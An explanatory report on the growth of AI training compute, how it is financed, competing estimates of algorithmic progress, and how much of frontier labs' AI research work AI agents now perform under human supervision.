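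*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. In December 2026, Our World in Data gave a rate of 4.3-fold a year. The highest estimate in its data is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, and many of those are the newest and strongest, so it is hard to tell from these data whether the largest training runs have kept to the trend since early 2025.

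The supply of chips is growing more slowly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total installed stock grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, measured in 8-bit arithmetic.

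| What is growing | Yearly growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | To 2026 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | 4× | 2023 to 2025 |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1–4.3× | Since 2010 |
| Record for a single data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Installed stock of AI chips | 3.3×, latest year 2.6× | Since 2022 |
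| AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Capital spending of the largest cloud companies | 1.7× | Recent years |

Some of these rates measure dollars and others measure computation. The largest cloud companies, often called hyperscalers, raise their capital spending by about 70% a year. Combined with a 1.5-fold yearly gain in price-performance, that matches the 2.5-fold yearly growth in chip sales measured in computation. Similarly, OpenAI's threefold growth in spending becomes about fourfold growth in capacity.

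The stock of computing capacity has grown faster than sales because it is young. Suppose manufacturers ship one unit of capacity in the first year and then 2.5 times as much each year as the year before. The total goes from 1 to 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, so it grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, gradually approaching 2.5-fold. Sales also surged in 2023, growing about sixfold a year, which raised the stock's growth rate for a while afterwards. Sales growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and suspects it is a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

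OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world's total AI compute grows because they are taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that the two used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. The rest served other cloud customers, smaller developers and recommendation systems such as Instagram's. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share reaches 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

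A developer can somewhat increase the compute used in a training run by devoting more of its chips to the run or letting it go on for longer, but both are one-off gains. A run that took two years would produce a worse model than those competitors had started training later on better chips.

### What each further gain costs

The scaling laws for language models usually take the form of a power law:

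error = constant × compute^(−α)

"Error" here means the part of a model's prediction error that more training can remove. If α = 0.05, for example, cutting this error by 10% requires (1/0.9)^(1/0.05) = (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2 times as much compute. Each further cut of 10% of the remaining error requires another 8.2-fold increase. If the first model cost $100 million to train, and prices and algorithms did not change, the next three would cost about $820 million, $6.8 billion and $56 billion.

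Steady progress from more compute requires compute to grow exponentially. When physical compute grows fourfold a year, a 10% cut takes about 18 months. With a flat budget and chips improving 1.5-fold a year, the same cut would take a little over five years.

The power law gives the cost of an improvement but is a poor guide to its value. A 10% drop in prediction error, which measures how well a model guesses the next word, may hardly matter for casual conversation yet determine whether an agent can finish a day's programming work. Customers' payments are a rough measure of that value. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, find that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. It then grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion a year. So far, revenue has grown about as fast as spending on compute.

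### Revenue and financing

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and Nvidia's chief executive has said it can reach $50 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay that much out of profits, so they mostly rent data centres, and someone else has to put up the capital.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's building programme. Investment funds and banks committed $34.5 billion to a company set up only to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If the payments stop, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for the equipment to be sold. Broadcom then covers any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.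 The other $4.5 billion has no such guarantee.

Lenders charge 8.5% on the part of the debt without a guarantee and 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part, which is $24 billion. The difference on that $24 billion is $660 million a year, which overstates the value of the guarantee because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. That amount is small compared with a compute bill of $40 billion a year, so expensive credit is not much of an obstacle for Anthropic.

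Five further companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct buildings with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Anthropic announced the programme when its annual revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders agreed to much of the financing before that revenue rose sharply. The organisers describe the chip lease as the first deal on a platform meant to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. In late October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to fund another deal, a $63 billion lease of Broadcom chips to Anthropic.

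Broadcom guarantees that deal too, which is a reason for caution. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales and have to cover its customer's debts at the same time. The guarantees make individual loans safer by concentrating the risk in a few suppliers, which can't keep adding guarantees indefinitely.

Other signs suggest that spending on compute is straining companies' finances. The five largest cloud companies pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure, and in June 2026 Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, draw on savings or sell shares to keep building at the same pace. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third, though Dina reports that TechCrunch considers this more likely to be temporary than a lasting problem.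 By April, investors had already become less interested in OpenAI's shares because the company was spending so heavily on compute, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than its annualized revenue in August. That revenue was over $40 billion, according to You and Bye, about three times the level of a year earlier. If compute spending tripled again in 2027 and revenue only doubled, OpenAI would need roughly $70 billion from investors or lenders for compute alone.

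Slower growth at one company might only mean that customers are switching to a competitor, so You and Bye look at the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. A plateau in that total would be a much stronger warning, but in August the total was still growing faster than in 2025. Anthropic's revenue alone rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third.

The Information reported in 2026 that capital was replacing compute as the main bottleneck, in connection with a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These cloud companies lack the cash flow of Google or Amazon, so they would probably run short of capital first.

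### Chips, memory, electricity and construction

In 2026, the physical supply of compute seems to have held developers back more than finance did. GPU rents rose by about 30% early in the year, and Anthropic is paying extra to get compute at short notice. If buyers were mainly short of money, rents would more likely have fallen. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

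Memory is probably the tightest part of that supply. High-bandwidth memory made up 52% of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% two years later, by Epoch AI's estimate. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of the chip analyst Dylan Patel's views, shortages of memory and logic chips will hold back AI well before the US electricity supply does. Output can still jump when a new chip design enters mass production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that the total computing power of the TPUs Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from more powerful TPU models.

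A data centre can't open without a connection to the grid. Epoch AI points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment is very different from an empty field. Anthropic's programme uses five sites from several developers, partly so that work can go ahead at all of them at once.

Power supply may be close to limiting how fast AI compute can grow. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which pays for roughly 26 gigawatts of new capacity at $38 billion per gigawatt. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States. If that share holds, the country would need about 19 gigawatts of new power a year. Patel thinks it can add about 20, through gas turbines, restarted nuclear plants and grid upgrades. If that is right, power supply can keep up with construction at today's pace, but not if that pace doubles every year.

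Electricity also limits how fast individual developers can expand. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027. If that number is 12, the example Epoch AI uses, capacity would grow 2.5 times a year. Three more years at that rate would bring OpenAI to almost 190 gigawatts at the end of 2030, more than a third of the average electricity use of the United States. More efficient chips ease this limit but can't remove it, because computation per watt improves by only about a third each year.

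Construction time makes all of these problems harder. Installing chips in a finished data centre is quick. CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips into use in early 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year. Finding a site, connecting it to the grid and putting up the building take much longer. Anthropic announced its programme in November 2025, the first racks were arriving by August 2026, and the lenders expect to have paid out $24 billion of the chip financing by summer 2027.

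A developer must therefore order compute a year or two before it knows how much it can sell. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, told an interviewer that small changes in monthly growth compound into "very, very different outcomes" over such a period (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Suppose a company orders compute expecting revenue to triple in each of two years, but revenue only doubles each year. It has then contracted for nine times its original compute and earns four times its original revenue. If compute took 58% of revenue at the start, it takes about 130% at the end. But a company that orders too little loses customers and research compute to its competitors. The risk of ordering too much may limit compute budgets long before lenders refuse to lend.

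### How long spending can keep tripling

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If spending triples annually, the number of years until it reaches a given share of output is

years = log(share × world output ÷ today's spending) ÷ log 3

Anthropic's $40 billion, for example, has to grow 30-fold to reach 1% of world output, which takes about 3.1 years. The table also includes OpenAI's planned $50 billion and, separately, the $1 trillion that all companies together invest in AI.

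| Starting point | 1% of output | 3% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, $40 billion, tripling | 3.1 years | 4.1 years | 5.2 years |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, $90 billion, tripling | 2.4 years | 3.4 years | 4.5 years |
| All AI investment, $1 trillion, tripling | 0.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| All AI investment, growing 70% a year | 0.3 years | 2.4 years | 4.7 years |

The table holds world output fixed. Ordinary growth of about 5% a year, before adjusting for inflation, would add at most half a year to any entry.

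Investment of all kinds makes up about a quarter of world output. If AI's share of output reached 10%, it would take two fifths of that investment. Savers, power companies and construction firms seem unlikely to manage this within five years unless AI has already made the economy much more productive. A share of 3% seems achievable, since the world spends somewhat less than that on its armed forces. On these figures, the two leading developers could keep tripling their spending until about 2029 or 2030, but total AI investment would pass 3% of output if it tripled twice.

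Cotra's ceiling on spending for a single training run is 1% of the largest economy's output, which would now be about $320 billion. Anthropic's entire compute budget would exceed that amount in two years if it kept tripling. A final training run uses only part of the budget, so spending on a single run would reach the ceiling somewhat later.

### What happens when spending growth stops

The argument for a slowdown is that larger budgets have supplied a big part of the growth in compute, and budgets can't outgrow the economy for long. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers will use up the compute they can take from others, perhaps within a few years. After that, increasing their compute fourfold a year would require capital spending on AI to more than double annually, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks such growth in spending, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, would be feasible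 only if AI began to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

At the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year, but it would grow only 4.5-fold without the growth in investment. If AGI needed a million times today's effective compute, a number chosen only for illustration, the full trend would get there in 5.7 years. If investment stopped growing after three years, it would take 7.4 years. It would take 9 years if algorithmic progress also slowed at that point, from threefold to twofold a year, because researchers no longer got ever more compute for experiments.

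If AGI needs only a thousand times today's effective compute, the trend reaches that level in under three years, and the slowdown comes too late to matter. The argument is therefore mostly relevant to the chance that AGI takes longer than expected, and gives little reason to think that AGI can't arrive before 2030.

Defenders of faster progress also reply that compute would keep growing after spending levels off, because companies would still add new chips every year, and each year's chips would be better. Suppose the computing power sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold, and spending on chips then stops growing while price-performance keeps improving 1.5-fold a year. If old chips stay in use, the total stock of computing power grows about 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. Compute growth would slow over several years, and Epoch AI itself sees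 no reason to expect a sudden "wall".

Developers can also get more from the chips they have. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. But much of that gain comes from newer chips with better memory, so it wouldn't continue at the same rate if companies bought fewer new chips.

The most ambitious reply is that revenue from AI will fund its growth. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI. They calculate that if revenue keeps tripling, it will match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't offer this as a realistic forecast, but use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have transformed the economy, in which case the limits in the table above would no longer apply.

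The record so far fits both views. Revenue growth sped up in 2026, though sceptics had good reason to expect it to slow as the companies got larger. You and Bye note that this may have been a one-time jump, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to do useful work at the end of 2025. ChatGPT set off a similar burst in 2023, and OpenAI's revenue growth fell from more than tenfold to threefold the year after. To keep budgets tripling, AI would have to cross another such threshold every year or two, each worth several times as much to customers as the last.

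## How much algorithms have improved, and why estimates differ

Genewein and colleagues put the growth in effective compute from better algorithms at about threefold a year, more than either cheaper chips or larger budgets contribute. This rate is the hardest of the three to check because researchers have to infer algorithmic efficiency from how well models perform, whereas chips have prices and companies report what they spend. Published estimates range from about 1.1 to almost 60 times a year because the data are poor and the estimates measure different things.

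### What counts as algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress covers almost any improvement that doesn't come from more or better chips. Some improvements change the architecture, which is the design of the network. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, so the model can have more weights without doing more arithmetic per token. Training methods include the rules for adjusting the weights and the choice between a larger model and more data. Developers improve the data by filtering out junk, paying experts to write examples, or having stronger models generate them. Post-training refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text, often by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Inference methods change how the finished model runs, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers.

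Some of this progress, such as models' ability to handle images and use tools, is hard to express as efficiency (Byrnes, 2026, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). Byrnes also warns about double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to run, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might call that a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who measures the company's growth in compute at constant utilisation has already counted it. Software that lets developers use shorter number formats can also be counted twice, because its benefit already shows up as more FLOP per dollar.

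### Measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance

To measure algorithmic efficiency, researchers usually compare the training compute that real models needed for the same score at two dates.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest models from ten major developers that scored at least 15%, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The training compute needed to reach that score fell from about 10^23.1 FLOP in January 2023 to 10^21.4 FLOP by early 2025 at the latest. That is a reduction of about 50-fold, or at least sixfold a year.

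When they included smaller developers, the gain rose from 50-fold to 8,000-fold. Comparisons of record holders can change this much because models vary widely in efficiency, so a single unusual model can set the record. Even after adjusting for developer and release period, Mertens and colleagues find that a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

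They get a steadier figure from a regression on all 809 models in their data. It estimates how much scores rise with compute and how much better later models score at the same compute, then calculates the increase in compute that would raise scores as much as that improvement. Between a period centred on spring 2023 and one centred on late 2024, progress shared by all developers had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute, or about 3.5 times as much each year. Compute still accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance.

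Comparisons of training costs in dollars also reflect cheaper hardware. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat, a small open model, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6 to this drop, better learning algorithms 5, engineering optimisations 2.5 and better data 8. By that estimate, the improvements other than hardware cut the cost 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. He offers the breakdown as a rough plausibility check, and GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards.

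### The historical baseline

The best-known estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data and error in predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They then fitted a scaling law in which weights and data both become more useful over time:

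error = A ÷ (weights × g^years)^α + B ÷ (data × h^years)^β

Here better algorithms make each weight count g times as much every year and each piece of data h times as much. The other letters are constants set by the fit. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times data, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by g × h each year. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and chose one that predicted held-out models well.

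One estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The range of two- to sixfold a year that Bengio and colleagues give also comes from a 2024 study. Growth in physical compute contributed more to performance over the period than better algorithms did.

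The equation assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. But the developers with the most compute may also have the best algorithms, and the two advantages are hard to separate in the fit. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the study's authors accepts that the true growth rate could therefore be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the confidence interval widens to 1.5- to 64-fold a year, although the central estimate hardly changes. The study also covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

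### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The equation also does not account for gains that depend on scale, such as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

Researchers started with a small modern transformer and swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimiser or the way the model tracks word order. Most of these swaps changed efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

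Then they trained three kinds of model over a range of sizes: the modern transformer, a version with several components returned to their 2017 form, and the LSTM. After subtracting the error that no amount of training can remove, they found that the modern transformer's error fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 and the LSTM's to compute^−0.067. To match a transformer, an LSTM therefore needs compute in proportion to

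(transformer's compute)^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) ≈ (transformer's compute)^1.39

The transformer's advantage grows with its compute raised to the power of 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large. By contrast, the modern transformer and the 2017 version had almost the same exponent, so years of refinements had shifted the curve slightly without making it much steeper.

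They found another scale-dependent gain by analysis. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under this rule, ten times the compute meant a model 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that model and data should grow about equally, by about 3.2 times each. The older rule wasted little compute in small runs but more and more as runs grew.

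When the results are extrapolated to 2023 budgets of about 10²² FLOP, the switch to transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, the corrected balance between model size and training data by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together by 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total, and the transformer alone for 72%.

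Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compare this total with the roughly 22,000-fold gain implied by the earlier study. Spread evenly over 2012 to 2023, their total comes to 2.1-fold a year and the earlier one to 2.5-fold, so the two rates are similar. Readers usually take the earlier study as evidence that the gain came from a steady stream of inventions, but the newer one suggests that developers got much of it by using one or two inventions at ever larger scale.

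The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude in compute. If the gap between the exponents were up to 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from an earlier version of the paper. Researchers have also put far more effort into tuning transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than this one did.

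The broad pattern has some independent support. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three widely used refinements together gave a 3.5-fold gain in tests on a small version of GPT-2. Based on a literature review, Josephson's team estimates that the transformer gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale.

### If compute stopped growing

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues consider a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and invents nothing. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but shows no progress when compared with an ordinary transformer, because it is always twice as efficient. With a fixed compute budget, the 63% would also fall to zero, because developers would keep the advantage the transformer already gives them but that advantage would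 stop increasing.

The scale-independent changes would continue, but they amounted to a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or only 9% a year. The researchers excluded better data and better tokenisers, which divide text into pieces, because the estimates were too uncertain. Including them at a factor of 3 for data and 1.7 for tokenisers would raise the rate to about 26% a year.

By the same extrapolation, the transformer already had about a 77-fold advantage at the scale of 2017, and larger runs raised it to 352-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the advantage was there as soon as developers switched, so the 88% figure doesn't mean that 88% of algorithmic progress would disappear if compute stopped growing. Another discovery as important as the transformer would bring a large gain even on a fixed compute budget. But this history contains only one discovery of that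 size in eleven years, and researchers might overlook the next one if its benefits only appear in runs too large for their budget. Runaway progress from software alone is therefore less likely, but still possible.

### How much comes from better data

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data explains most of the measured gain. But he sees signs that algorithms in the narrow sense have started to matter more, including the success of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and a new optimiser called Muon.

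In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) tested the claim using a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained combinations of these with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one was worth a factor of 12, and switching recipes over the same period was worth a factor of 3.7.

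Changing both at once gave a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is much less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12 by 3.7, so here too the improvements overlap. It's also well below the historical baseline, as one would expect if many gains only appear in larger runs.

The result may not carry over to frontier models. Dwarkesh Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity and benefit most from carefully chosen data, while a large model can learn from almost anything. Much work on model design also helped keep very large runs from failing, and experiments with small runs don't measure that benefit. Most of their datasets are better selections from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed stock of text only so far. They didn't test synthetic data, which might get around that limit.

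### Why newer estimates are higher

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of ability. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests and captures some of the gains from post-training. The main estimate of algorithmic progress is 6-fold a year, with confidence intervals for different model families ranging from 2-fold to 50-fold. A simpler regression on the same data gives 20-fold.

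Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, instead estimates how much less compute later developers need each year to match a given level of ability. For each level, he tracks the least compute any model has needed so far. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is close to 60-fold.

These figures describe how quickly others can catch up, which can be much easier than getting there first. Followers can distill a larger model, and the calculation leaves out the compute used to train that model. Missing data can also distort the result. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 may have reached one level before Grok 3 and with less compute, but he had no good estimate of o1's compute. Including o1 could have made the decline at that level less steep.

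This method sometimes gives absurd results when there are few data points. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, for which there is very little public data on compute. At that rate, algorithms would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. The author finds this hard to explain by changes in architecture, and suspects that better data and scale-dependent gains contributed. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a recent open model that took about as much compute to train and scores far better. This comparison implies a lower rate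 of two- to fivefold a year.

Part of the difference may be real, because progress could have sped up since 2023. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some science and maths tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. But they cost much more to run, so a measure based only on training compute overstates the savings.

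### What falling prices measure

The compute used for inference is rarely public, but prices offer evidence about it. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues combined benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the price of running each model on a whole benchmark, including its reasoning tokens. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year.

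One estimate of algorithmic progress uses the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. Competition among hosts should keep those prices close to cost, so a fall is less likely to come from shrinking profit margins. Adjusting the fall for cheaper hardware leaves a threefold yearly gain from algorithms. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Tadepalli reports a 3.2-fold yearly gain, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

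This threefold rate measures the change in the cost of running a model, while the historical baseline measures the change in the cost of training one, so their similarity doesn't confirm the baseline. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold rate. If so, the gain depends on continued progress in the largest models. The savings also apply only at a fixed score, and the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

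Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find a faster decline. They tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and found that it fell 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

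For a customer, this is probably the most useful number of all. It doesn't measure algorithmic progress, because a price has several parts:

price per answer = FLOP per answer × cost per FLOP × markup

Better algorithms mainly reduce the FLOP per answer. New chips and better utilisation reduce the cost per FLOP, and competition reduces the markup. Suppose the first company to reach some level of ability charges five times its costs. If competitors later force it to charge only 1.7 times its costs, the price falls about threefold with no technical progress.

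Roodman and Bye find that the price of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the decline may slow because companies briefly charge a premium for new abilities.

Developers can also lower a model's price per answer by using more compute to train it. A small model can match a larger one if it is trained on far more data than would be efficient for training alone. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in inference compute takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

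### Which estimate suits which question

| Estimate | Held fixed | Yearly gain | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Error in predicting text | 2.7× | How fast did pre-training improve while compute was growing? |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, all changes | Error in predicting text, compared with an LSTM | 2.1× | Which inventions produced the past gains? |
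| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, scale-independent changes | Error in predicting text, at any scale | 1.1× | What would small refinements add if compute stopped growing? |
| Dwarkesh Patel and Han | Benchmark score, in small runs | 1.6× | How much do public recipes and data help a developer with little compute? |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score, adjusted for developer | 3.5× | How fast does the whole field improve? |
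| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined score on many benchmarks | 6× | How fast do recent models improve, including some post-training? |
| Scher | Level of ability, least compute so far | 16× (median) | How soon can others match today's best model? |
| Gundlach and colleagues, *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score, without hardware and competition | 3× | How much more AI work can the same chips do? |
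| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | 13× | What will customers pay? |

If compute keeps growing on trend, a forecast can reasonably assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. That rate is close to the estimates for pre-training and for the field as a whole, though it may be too low if post-training has sped up progress. If compute stalls, the historical evidence suggests a rate nearer 1.1- to 1.6-fold a year, plus a small chance each year of a discovery like the transformer.

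Averaging the estimates can hide this distinction. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the inference estimate and divides the rest equally among the historical baseline, the scale-independent rate and a study of image recognition. The result is 2.5-fold a year, although one of his inputs is 3.2 and another only 1.1. The price figure of 13 needs the most care in a forecast of effective compute because it already reflects better chips, and multiplying it by a 1.5-fold yearly gain in hardware would count them twice.

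## What AI systems contribute to algorithmic research

People invented the transformer, corrected the balance between model size and data, and found most of the smaller improvements behind these estimates. By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the code at leading developers and running many of the experiments that test such ideas. People still chose most of the ideas and decided which ones went into a full-size model.

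### The research cycle

A project might start with an idea for a better optimiser. A researcher writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and works out whether the difference is real. If it is, the team repeats the test on larger models and may eventually use the new optimiser in a main training run.

In June 2026 Epoch AI divided the work at frontier developers into 62 tasks and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Globaia, a website that charts global trends, reproduces the ratings. AI already led in writing and reviewing code, generating training data and launching runs. Choosing what to work on, allocating compute and deciding what ships stayed at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. No task reached level 5. Epoch AI calls the ratings best guesses, but reports from OpenAI and Anthropic give a similar picture:

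| Step | What AI systems did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | Suggested next steps | Set priorities and picked the problems |
| Write code | Wrote most of it and did a first review | Set the goal and approved the changes |
| Run experiments | Launched and monitored runs, fixed crashes | Decided which runs deserved compute |
| Read results | Analysed data and proposed explanations | Judged which results to trust |
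| Scale up | Helped to keep large runs working | Decided what to scale, pause or release |

High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Models may be getting better at the judgement that planning requires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test based on 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave its models the session record up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's answer with what the researcher had done. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude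 has better judgement than researchers do. Choosing the next step is also much easier than choosing a research problem.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and is now about as good. People still have to check the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review is the new constraint.

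Researchers increasingly ask an agent for help when an experiment breaks. One OpenAI team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting because attendance had fallen so far. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging flag in about two hours. Anthropic estimates this would normally have taken two to three days. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute by then.

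Agents still need supervision on longer tasks. At OpenAI, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded.

People have kept the most control over the last step. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, studied Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026. It concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers there described "signs of life".

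### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic sorted the work of making its models into 378 categories, from designing experiments to repairing broken training runs. Each month it rates how much of each category's work Claude does, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. The resulting index weights each category by the staff time it takes, as Tadepalli notes.

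"AI leads" means Claude takes a high-level request, does most of the task and hands the result to a person for approval. The share of work at this level rose from 1% in March 2026 to 12% in May and 26% in August. In August, Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but fully automated none of it. A year earlier, it had mostly assisted.

Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings and compared them with ratings from its staff. The two sets matched exactly 59% of the time and to within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task matched exactly only 35% of the time, so Claude's ratings seem no worse than a person's. But the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is blurry. Anthropic publishes only the overall shares, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI-led quarter includes the work that matters most for progress.

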